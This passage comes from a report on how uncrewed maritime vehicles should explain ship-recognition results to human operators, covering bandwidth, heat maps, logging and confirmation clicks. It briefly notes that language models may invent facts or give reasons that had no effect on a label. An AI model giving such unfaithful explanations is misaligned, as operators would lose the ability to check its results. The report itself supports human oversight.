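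| Reference image and its age | No tag | Describe the age of sources |
| Model version | Tags for the algorithm | Describe the methodology |
| Check by a person | No tag | No separate rule, since an analyst is responsible for the text |

The directive therefore requires most of what the video format lacks. But it governs analysis written by people, and a recognition result may reach an operator before any analyst has written about it.

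A companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, says that analysts must take the description of an intelligence source from the source document, and must indicate and explain any substantial change to it. The same rule would help with recognition results, where "possible patrol boat, one image" can become "patrol boat" after two retellings. ODNI also has a technical specification for recording citations, partly so that the people who collect intelligence can see how often others use what they collect.

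Neither directive was written with image classifiers in mind. McMahon (2024) asked whether AI could meet the analytic standards and called for an update to ICD 203 that would make clear who is responsible for the analysis. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a separate directive issued that January, partly addresses this by keeping staff responsible for analysis that draws on AI and requiring that they be able to challenge and reject its findings. Agencies must also list their models in a central registry and, as far as practicable, keep data traceable from input to output. A report could then save space by pointing to the registry entry for the model version. An operator on a ship might not have access to the registry, so the report would still have to include the few facts that matter at sea.

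### A label of origin

The same directive requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. It allows exceptions for security and operational reasons. Less than five months later, Vice Admiral Whitworth described NGA's label for machine-made products.

Breaking Defense reported that the label is a template around the product with the words "machine-generated GEOINT". Software uses information about each product to fill in the details, so they vary. NGA would not release a picture of the template or its full wording, so outsiders can't tell how much detail it gives beyond which steps were automated.

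NGA has also announced a pilot programme to accredit computer vision models. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes accreditation as a way to assess their robustness and reliability, which could give readers information that a label of origin lacks. The same page lists model accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance among Maven's achievements, but older figures cited by Air Force Times put Maven well below human analysts. A reader who sees only "machine-generated" cannot tell which description fits the model used. The model's name and its test results in similar conditions would be more useful than that label.

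A label of origin helps the reader judge how likely a result is to be right. Suppose 90% of the results that analysts have checked are right, compared with 70% of those that nobody has checked. Labelling a result as unchecked then lowers a reasonable reader's expectation from 90% to 70%, which may be enough to prompt a request for a second look. But every unchecked result has the same label, so it can't help the reader find the 30% that are wrong.

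If NGA puts the label only on products that no person has touched, readers may also assume that an unlabelled product has had a proper check. But the analyst may have studied the image for ten minutes or approved 400 results in an hour. "Checked by a person" covers both cases, as Mysyshyn's remark about the approval button suggests. A report should record what the person did, such as opening the image, comparing it with the alternatives or changing the label. The software can log most of this automatically.

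### What users asked for

Most published studies of what users want predate 2025, and few deal with image recognition, but they still support several items on the list.

A report should give the size of the smallest detail that the image can show as well as the name of the camera, because some readers won't know from the name what the camera can show. *Human Factors in Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance* (Bakdash, Pizzocaro and Preece, 2014) describes interviews from 2013 in which 14 US soldiers with reconnaissance experience discussed what hindered their work. Some considered themselves experts on what each sensor could show, while others said they ought to know but didn't. The researchers attributed this lack of knowledge to a lack of formal training, differences between training and real conditions, and upgrades that change the sensors.

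The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab and its partners visited several US bases to help them design the display for Smart Sensor, an AI system that lets a drone carry out reconnaissance and report targets by itself. According to a June 2022 poster, they consulted 17 people at March Air Force Base, including sensor operators and pilots, and 33 at two other Air Force bases. They also met 22 people at a Marine Corps base and 11 from organisations that process and report imagery. They asked those 11 what information a report needs, but the poster doesn't list the answers.

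The poster describes design decisions that came out of the visits. People in different roles get different information, and some features are meant to make the machine's errors easier to notice. The designers also introduced a "competency measure", which combines the usual confidence with how much training the software has had on the task. The measure is meant to make 90% confidence count for less if the classifier learned the type from 20 images than from 5,000, but the poster gives no formula.

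In *Explainable AI Solutions for the U.S. Coast Guard Command Center*, Haque, Lapadula and colleagues (2024) worked with Boston watchstanders, who answer distress calls and coordinate rescues. Each participant wrote down at least ten ideas for using AI or automation in search and rescue. The group then sorted the ideas and voted, and chose automatic data entry over more dramatic suggestions such as recommending which boats to send.

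The watchstanders then drew storyboards of the software doing a task well and badly. They worried about its safety in life-or-death situations, liability, and the time they would spend correcting it. The researchers built mock-ups of software that turns a radio call into a short written summary, highlights the words in the transcript that led to the summary, and underlines doubtful ones. In one example, the software transcribed "No Oars" as "no, ours", which could leave a rescuer unaware that a boat was adrift.

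One watchstander liked being able to "go directly to the source in the transcript". For a ship contact, the equivalent is the image chip. Participants also asked the researchers to remove the live transcript during a call, because it could distract or bias the person listening. An operator who sees a label before the picture might be biased in the same way.

These studies record what people wanted, which may not be what helps them. Half of the French mine hunters saw some use in heat maps that had not improved their classifications. The Coast Guard mock-ups weren't working software, so Haque and colleagues couldn't test whether the links to the transcript helped anyone catch an error.

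### A specimen report

Suppose an uncrewed boat photographs a vessel at dusk and sends this message:

*Contact 17. Patrol boat, 72%. 54°31′ N, 11°12′ E. 14 March, 17:21 UTC.*

An operator would probably conclude that the contact is a patrol boat, with about three chances in four. Here is the full report on the same invented contact, with the error that each added item could expose:

| Item | Entry | Error it could expose |
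|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Almost certainly a vessel. Likely a trawler (67%), unlikely a patrol boat (33%). Individual not identified. | The reader takes the top label as settled, or a type as a particular ship. |
| Confidence in the basis | Low. One image in poor light. | The reader takes a percentage for strong evidence. |
| Origin of the figures | The image favours a patrol boat by 3 to 1. Assumption: trawlers outnumber patrol boats by 6 to 1 here (February traffic count). | The classifier's figure ignores local traffic, or the traffic has changed. |
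| Sensor | Daylight camera, range 4.2 km, 23 cm per pixel. | The image is too coarse to show the feature behind the label. |
| Source image | Frame 20417, chip attached. | Two reports based on one frame look like two sightings. |
| Deciding evidence | Object on the foredeck, 9 pixels wide, either a gun or a winch. Stern hidden. A net gantry there would point to a trawler. | The software has mistaken a winch for a gun. |
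| Match | Patrol boat photographed in May 2019, similarity 0.83. Her sister ship, 0.82. Gallery of 640 naval vessels, no trawlers. | The gallery could only return a naval vessel, the two sisters are indistinguishable, or the photograph is out of date. |
| Sources not used | Boat's own radar. No identity signal received. | Another sensor contradicts the label. |
| Earlier report | "Trawler" at 15:05, same model version. | The track has jumped to another ship, or the label depends on the viewing angle. |
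| Model | Version 4.2, installed 2 March. No mistakes on 14 test images of trawlers from this angle. | The test results belong to an older version, or there are too few of them. |
| Check by a person | Operator zoomed in at 17:24 and could not name the object on the foredeck. | The reader assumes that someone has confirmed the label. |

The two versions favour different types of ship, although both start from the same output. The classifier gave 72% to "patrol boat", 24% to "trawler" and 4% to everything else. Assume that these figures were well calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of patrol boats and trawlers. Leaving the last 4% aside, the odds of a patrol boat in these waters are

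(72 / 24) × (1 / 6) = 1 / 2

which gives 33% for a patrol boat and 67% for a trawler. The result depends heavily on the traffic count. If a naval exercise has brought in as many patrol boats as there are trawlers, the odds go back to 3 to 1 and the patrol boat to 75%. The report therefore marks the count as an assumption, as ICD 203 asks, so that a reader who knows about the exercise can correct it.

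Receiving software could calculate the size of a pixel from data that ST 0903 already carries. With a field of view of 6°, or 0.105 radians, and a frame 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel covers

4,200 m × 0.105 / 1,920 ≈ 0.23 m

at the ship's distance. The object on the foredeck is therefore about two metres wide, which fits a small gun or a winch. Zooming in further would not help, because the image contains no finer detail.

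A look at the stern would help far more. Suppose 95% of local trawlers have a net gantry and 5% of patrol boats have a frame that looks like one. Seeing such a frame would multiply the odds of a trawler by 19, from 2:1 to 38:1, which is a probability of about 97%. Seeing a bare stern would lower the probability to about 10%. Either way, one new picture could settle the type for most purposes, and the operator would know from the report to point the camera at the stern.

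The entry on the model helps readers avoid reading too much into a clean test record. By the formula for small test sets, a model that makes no mistakes on 14 images could still have an error rate of 19%. If engineers find after the mission that version 4.2 confuses winches with guns, they can use the version number to trace every report it produced and warn the recipients.

Some readers won't receive the whole report. The soldiers Bakdash and colleagues interviewed said that secrecy kept information from lower-ranking units and allies, and that lowering its classification could take weeks or months. An allied ship might receive the judgement on Contact 17 without the image chip, the camera's resolution or anything about the gallery. The sender should then mark those entries as withheld. Otherwise, a blank beside "check by a person" could mean that nobody checked, that the software doesn't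 record checks or that someone removed the entry, and each calls for a different response.

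## When and how to deliver the explanation

The first message about Contact 17 is only 70 characters long, but the full report also needs a picture. The uncrewed boat has to produce both on a small computer with limited power and send them over a link that may drop out. The boat's operator may also be watching a dozen other contacts.

### What fits through the link

Radio waves fade quickly in water, so a submerged vehicle has to use sound to send data more than a short distance. According to *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024), long-distance, low-frequency links carry tens to hundreds of bits per second, and links spanning a few kilometres carry kilobits per second. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (Robb, Willners and colleagues, 2018) describes sea trials with modems that sent up to 13.9 kilobits per second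 and had a maximum range of 3.5 kilometres.

A vehicle at the surface can communicate by satellite. Iridium advertises send speeds of up to 22 kbit/s for its Certus 100 service. L3Harris' *Enhanced Short Burst Data (ESBD) Service* offers secure messages at up to 2 kbit/s.

To compare these links, the table uses four items of the following sizes:

- The label is the 70-character message, which takes 560 bits.
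- The heat map is a grid of 14 by 14 values, or 1,568 bits, which the receiving software stretches over the picture.
- The image chip is 256 by 256 pixels. Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AquaScope*, report that a low-quality JPEG of this size takes at least 80 seconds at 0.6 kbit/s, which implies about 48,000 bits.
- The full frame is 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. With the same compression it would take about 1.5 million bits.

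| | Long-range acoustic, 100 bit/s | Satellite messages, 2 kbit/s | Acoustic up to 3.5 km, 13.9 kbit/s | Satellite data, 22 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 5.6 s | 0.3 s | 0.04 s | 0.03 s |
| Heat map | 16 s | 0.8 s | 0.1 s | 0.07 s |
| Image chip | 8 min | 24 s | 3.5 s | 2.2 s |
| Full frame | 4.2 h | 13 min | 109 s | 69 s |

These are best cases, with no interruptions and no other traffic. Sound also takes 2.3 seconds to travel 3.5 kilometres. Transmission errors can ruin a picture. In simulations by Tian and colleagues, more than half of the JPEG images could not be opened when more than 0.5% of the bits were wrong.

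The heat map adds little to the transmission time if the vehicle sends only the grid, but the operator can't use it without the picture. According to an older document from the WMO, the UN's weather agency, one of Iridium's short messages can hold up to 1,960 bytes, or 340 bytes with a lightweight modem. The label and heat map together take 266 bytes, so they fit in one 340-byte message, while the image chip would need 18 messages of that size.

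Low-quality JPEGs also blur fine detail, and the object on Contact 17's foredeck is only nine pixels wide. The boat could instead send an uncompressed greyscale crop of 64 by 64 pixels around the object. The crop would take about 33,000 bits, a third less than the chip, and cover 15 metres of the ship. The operator would lose the view of the whole vessel but would see the foredeck as sharply as the camera recorded it.

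### Pictures that the receiver completes

Tian and colleagues compress images much further with a generative model. The sender encodes the image as 256 numbers, each representing one of 1,024 learned patterns, and a neural network at the other end generates a picture from them. The standard version takes 2,560 bits, about a nineteenth of the JPEG's size. The picture also stays readable when some of the numbers arrive wrong, because the network fills the gaps with plausible content.

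A picture generated at the receiver is fine for divers who want to share a view, but risky when the picture is evidence. Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Cross-Modal Semantic Successive Refinement for Generative Image Communication over Underwater Acoustic Channels* that generated details may differ from the original when too little visual information gets through. Their system sends compressed image features and a written description, and the receiver uses both to generate the picture.

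If the description mentioned a gun on the foredeck, the picture might show a gun more clearly than the camera did. If the gun was a recognition error, the operator would be checking the label against a picture based partly on the same error. Pei and colleagues ran their simulations on everyday photographs, so they didn't test this. The operator's display should at least mark such a picture as a reconstruction, and the vehicle should keep the original.

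Sending only selected parts of the real image also saves bandwidth. *Above and Below* (2026) describes robots that map an area together by exchanging sonar data. Their software selects the pixels that stand out from their surroundings and compresses them into rectangles, which reduced average traffic to between 1 and 3.4 kbit/s in three environments. This works for matching bright echoes, but it would probably discard the shadow that a mine hunter needs. *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) similarly warns that heavy compression may remove information that another task needs later.

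### The cost of computing a heat map

A heat map takes little time to send but can take a long time to compute. For RISE, Karus and colleagues ran their classifier on 14,400 masked copies of each image. They didn't publish running times, so take 35 runs per second, the speed of a military object detector on a powerful graphics processor:

14,400 / 35 ≈ 411 seconds

In those seven minutes, a vessel travelling at 20 knots would cover 4.2 kilometres, the full distance between Contact 17 and the boat. Karus and colleagues' classifier is a different, fairly small network, so it may run much faster. At 1,000 runs per second, the map would take 14 seconds. But a small drone's computer would be slower than that graphics processor.

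Grad-CAM needs one ordinary run and one backward pass to calculate the gradients. A backward pass typically takes about twice as long as an ordinary run, so at the same speed of 35 runs per second, the map would take about 0.09 seconds. That is 4,800 times faster than RISE. The speed is of little use if the map covers the whole ship, as Grad-CAM's did for the Kulmbach class.

Engineers can make RISE faster by using fewer masks. Using a quarter of the masks takes a quarter of the time but doubles the random error in the map. Each run gives a score for every label, so RISE can produce maps for all the labels from the same runs. The submarine officer's second map would therefore have taken almost no extra time.

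The vehicle could also send the image chip to a receiving station, where a larger computer would run a copy of the classifier and compute the map. Compressing the chip may change the classifier's scores, so the station should first check that the copy gives the same label as the vehicle's classifier, with nearly the same confidence. If it doesn't, the map explains a different result. The copy should also use the same number format, since engineers often round a network's numbers to make it run on a small processor. Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI*, warn that such rounding may change the explanation.

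### Explaining every result or only some

Al-Omari and colleagues built the detector that runs at 35 frames per second. It is part of Digital Shield, a system that finds 12 classes of object in aerial images, including tanks, warships and civilian vehicles. The detector runs continuously, but the system computes an explanation only in three cases:

- The label belongs to a priority class, such as a tank or a weapon.
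- The confidence lies in an uncertain range, for example 0.4 to 0.6.
- The operator asks for an explanation.

The explanations use SHAP, which is based on the same Shapley values that Li and colleagues used to measure the influence of the background in radar images. Al-Omari and colleagues give no computing time for an explanation and have not yet tested the system with operators. Their rate of 35 frames per second applies only to a ground station, and they expect to have to compress the network before it can run on a drone.

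The time such triggers save depends on the method. At 35 runs per second, RISE would take 114 hours to explain 1,000 results and almost six hours to explain 5% of them. Grad-CAM could explain all 1,000 in about a minute and a half.

When the explanation method is fast, the operator's attention limits how many maps can be reviewed. The software could store a map for every result but display only a few. Investigators would then have maps even for results that nobody questioned at the time.

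### Errors that trigger nothing

A trigger that shows an explanation only when confidence is low misses errors made with high confidence. In the invented calibration test with 100 contacts, 28 labels were wrong. A trigger for confidences between 0.4 and 0.6 would have selected 20 contacts and caught nine of these errors. Ten of the 19 errors it would have missed had an average confidence of 0.95.

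The range can also miss results with very low confidence, such as the whaler's top score of 28%. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB avoid this by comparing the scores for "civilian" and "military" instead.

Adding more triggers doesn't necessarily help. Suppose Digital Shield labels a tank "civilian vehicle" with a confidence of 0.9. A civilian vehicle is probably not a priority class, the confidence is outside the range, and the operator has no obvious reason to ask. An operator used to getting explanations for doubtful results may take the lack of one as a sign that the label is safe. Some staff reportedly relied on Maven in this way before the strike on Minab.

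One remedy is to have people check some confident results at random. Suppose 2% of 1,000 confident labels are wrong and an analyst checks 50. On average, the analyst will find one of the 20 errors, so random checks offer little protection for any particular contact. They are much better at showing when the confidence figures are wrong. If the software reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, 50 checks should find about ten errors instead of two or three. To make these checks, the analyst needs a closer picture or another sensor.

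To catch individual errors, the software needs triggers that don't depend on confidence. It could prompt a check when the classifier and the image-matching system give different results, as they did for one Kulmbach-class ship, or when the label changes while the software is tracking the same vessel. It could also prompt one when the ship's embedding is far from every known type or there are no reference images from the current angle. All of these triggers miss some errors, though not all the same ones.

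These triggers may select more contacts than one person can examine. The software could then rank them by the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. If a mistake about an approaching vessel would do ten times as much harm as one about a distant vessel, the approaching vessel should rank higher even if its chance of error is 10% and the distant vessel's is 45%.

### Alert, evidence and record

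An uncrewed vehicle can deliver its information in layers, as the submarine's software did. It sends a short alert immediately, sends the picture and heat map when someone needs them, and keeps the full record on board until it returns.

The alert has to make sense on its own because the link may fail before anything else arrives. "Patrol boat, 72%" would mislead an operator who never received the rest. "Trawler likely, patrol boat possible. Foredeck object unclear, stern hidden" is longer but still fits easily into one small message. The vehicle could also protect the alert with more error-correcting bits than the picture. Pei and colleagues similarly give different parts of their data different levels of protection.

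Sending the evidence only on request delays it. At a range of 3.5 kilometres, the request and the reply each travel for 2.3 seconds and the chip takes another 3.5 seconds to send, so the operator waits at least eight seconds. On a link of 100 bits per second, the chip alone takes eight minutes to send. For an important contact, the vehicle should start sending the evidence straight after the alert. A vehicle that is trying to stay hidden might still have to wait, because others can hear its transmissions.

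An operator who has already examined a contact also needs to know when something about it changes. In the white paper's military camp scenario, when a vehicle turns onto a road that leads straight to the camp, its picture on the officer's screen blinks red until the officer clicks on it. When several contacts are on the screen, the blinking draws attention to the one that has changed.

### Asking the vehicle

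Typed conversation suits a slow link far better than pictures do, because a question and answer of 100 characters each take 16 seconds to send at 100 bits per second. The best-documented system of this kind is MIRIAM, which SeeByte and Heriot-Watt University developed in a project of Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Operators can ask it, for example, how far a survey has progressed or whether a vehicle has a fault.

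MIRIAM keeps a database of status data from the vehicles. When an operator types a question, the software uses fixed rules to convert it into a database query and puts the result into a prepared sentence. It can therefore report only what the database contains, which may be out of date.

*Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) tested MIRIAM with 16 employees of the company that makes the vehicles' control software. The participants followed a simulated mission at eight times normal speed and answered eight questions about it. They got 85% right on average, and those who used the chat more tended to do better. But everyone had the chat, so the study can't show that using it caused the better answers. MIRIAM answered 86% of the participants' questions appropriately, or 79% counting misspelled and off-topic ones.

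In the sea trials, MIRIAM's software had trouble with vehicles that were available only intermittently, through acoustic messages. This problem didn't appear in simulation because the simulated vehicles were always within Wi-Fi range. A system like this should show the time of its information, such as "as of 14:02", so that an operator doesn't mistake an old status for the current one.

MIRIAM also answers "why" and "why not" questions about a vehicle's behaviour. To prepare these answers, the researchers had an expert watch recorded missions and explain aloud what the vehicles were doing. Robb and colleagues point out that this works even if a neural network controls the vehicle, because the method doesn't require looking inside the network. But since the answers are based on the expert's explanations, they may be plausible without being faithful to how the vehicle actually chose its behaviour.

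A later project at Heriot-Watt used a decision tree, a series of simple yes-or-no rules, to imitate a vehicle's decisions and then explained the tree. SRPe's *Explainable AI and Autonomy for the Maritime Domain* reports that the tree matched the vehicle's decisions 90% of the time in simulation and 99% in a real trial with fewer kinds of task. When the two differ, the operator gets an explanation for a decision the vehicle didn't make.

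Newer designs use large language models, which can handle questions that nobody prepared for. In *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations*, Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026) give several such models information from an ontology to keep their decisions tied to knowledge of the field, and have tested the system in simulation. In *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026) of NATO's maritime research centre suggest that an onboard language model could also help choose what to transmit. They would limit these models to advice for now, because the models invent facts and have trouble working out the order and causes of events. Their proposal is based on experience at sea, not on an experiment.

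None of these projects tested questions about why software gave a contact its label. "How old is the reference photograph?" would suit a system like MIRIAM, since the answer is a stored date. "Is there a net gantry on the stern?" would require a model on board to analyze the image. The answer would take seconds to send, rather than the minutes needed for the picture, but the operator couldn't check it without the picture. "Why a patrol boat?" is the riskiest question, because a language model could generate a reason that had no effect on the label.

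### What the vehicle has to record

An investigator who wants to reconstruct a result needs these items from the vehicle and the operator's station:

| Item in the log | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The image as the model received it | A compressed copy can produce a different label |
| Model version, number format, list of labels and thresholds | An update to any of them can change the result |
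| All the scores, including those of rejected labels | A rerun on another processor may give slightly different numbers |
| The random masks, or the starting number that generates them | RISE draws new masks each time, so the map would change |
| Gallery version and the list of best matches | New photographs can change which ship ranks first |
| What the vehicle sent, what arrived and what the screen showed | The operator may have decided before the picture arrived |
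| The operator's actions, with times | They show what the operator opened, changed or ignored |

Storage is a much smaller problem than transmission. An uncompressed colour frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes 6.2 megabytes, so frames for 1,000 contacts would fit on an ordinary memory card. Saving every frame at 35 per second would take almost 800 gigabytes an hour, but the compression used for the image chip would reduce this to about 24 gigabytes. The compressed video is worth keeping because the contact log doesn't include vessels that the detector missed.

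The clocks on the vehicle and at the operator's station must also agree, or the log may show a decision before the alert that prompted it. Celi and colleagues describe a similar difficulty after faults at sea, when operators have to use records made by different devices at different times to work out which part failed first. They suggest that a language model could draft the sequence of events. An investigator would have to check each step against the log.

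The vehicle can also send a digital fingerprint of the record with the alert. This is a short number calculated from the data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. A common type is 256 bits long and takes 2.6 seconds to send on the slowest link in the table. Investigators could use it to check that the record they recover is the original, but it can't replace a record that sinks with the vehicle.

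### What a click proves

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB want the system to require and log a confirming click after each step. The submarine officer's click on "analyse" also opens the heat maps, so an investigator couldn't tell from that click alone whether the officer had read the warning or only wanted to see the next screen.

Even if the log also shows that the warning was on the screen, the click proves only that someone pressed the button at a certain time while it was there, not that they read the warning, understood it or agreed with the label. The white paper doesn't test how reliably a click indicates attention.

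Confirming a result 0.3 seconds after a long warning appears is strong evidence that the operator didn't read it, but a 30-second delay is only weak evidence of careful thought, because the operator may have been looking at another contact. Operators who have to confirm hundreds of results may also start clicking out of habit.

A more informative action would require the operator to look at the image. The software could ask for the operator's own label before it shows the classifier's, or ask the operator to mark the feature that decided the identification. Both take longer than a click, so they suit the few results on which a serious decision depends. A wrong mark would also help an investigator. If the submarine officer had marked the harpoon and called it a gun, the investigator could see from the log what the officer had misunderstood.

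Instructors can measure how reliable an operator's confirmations are by adding known mistakes to recorded missions. If an operator confirms 18 of 20 wrong labels in such an exercise, that operator's confirmations on a real mission are weak evidence that the labels were right.
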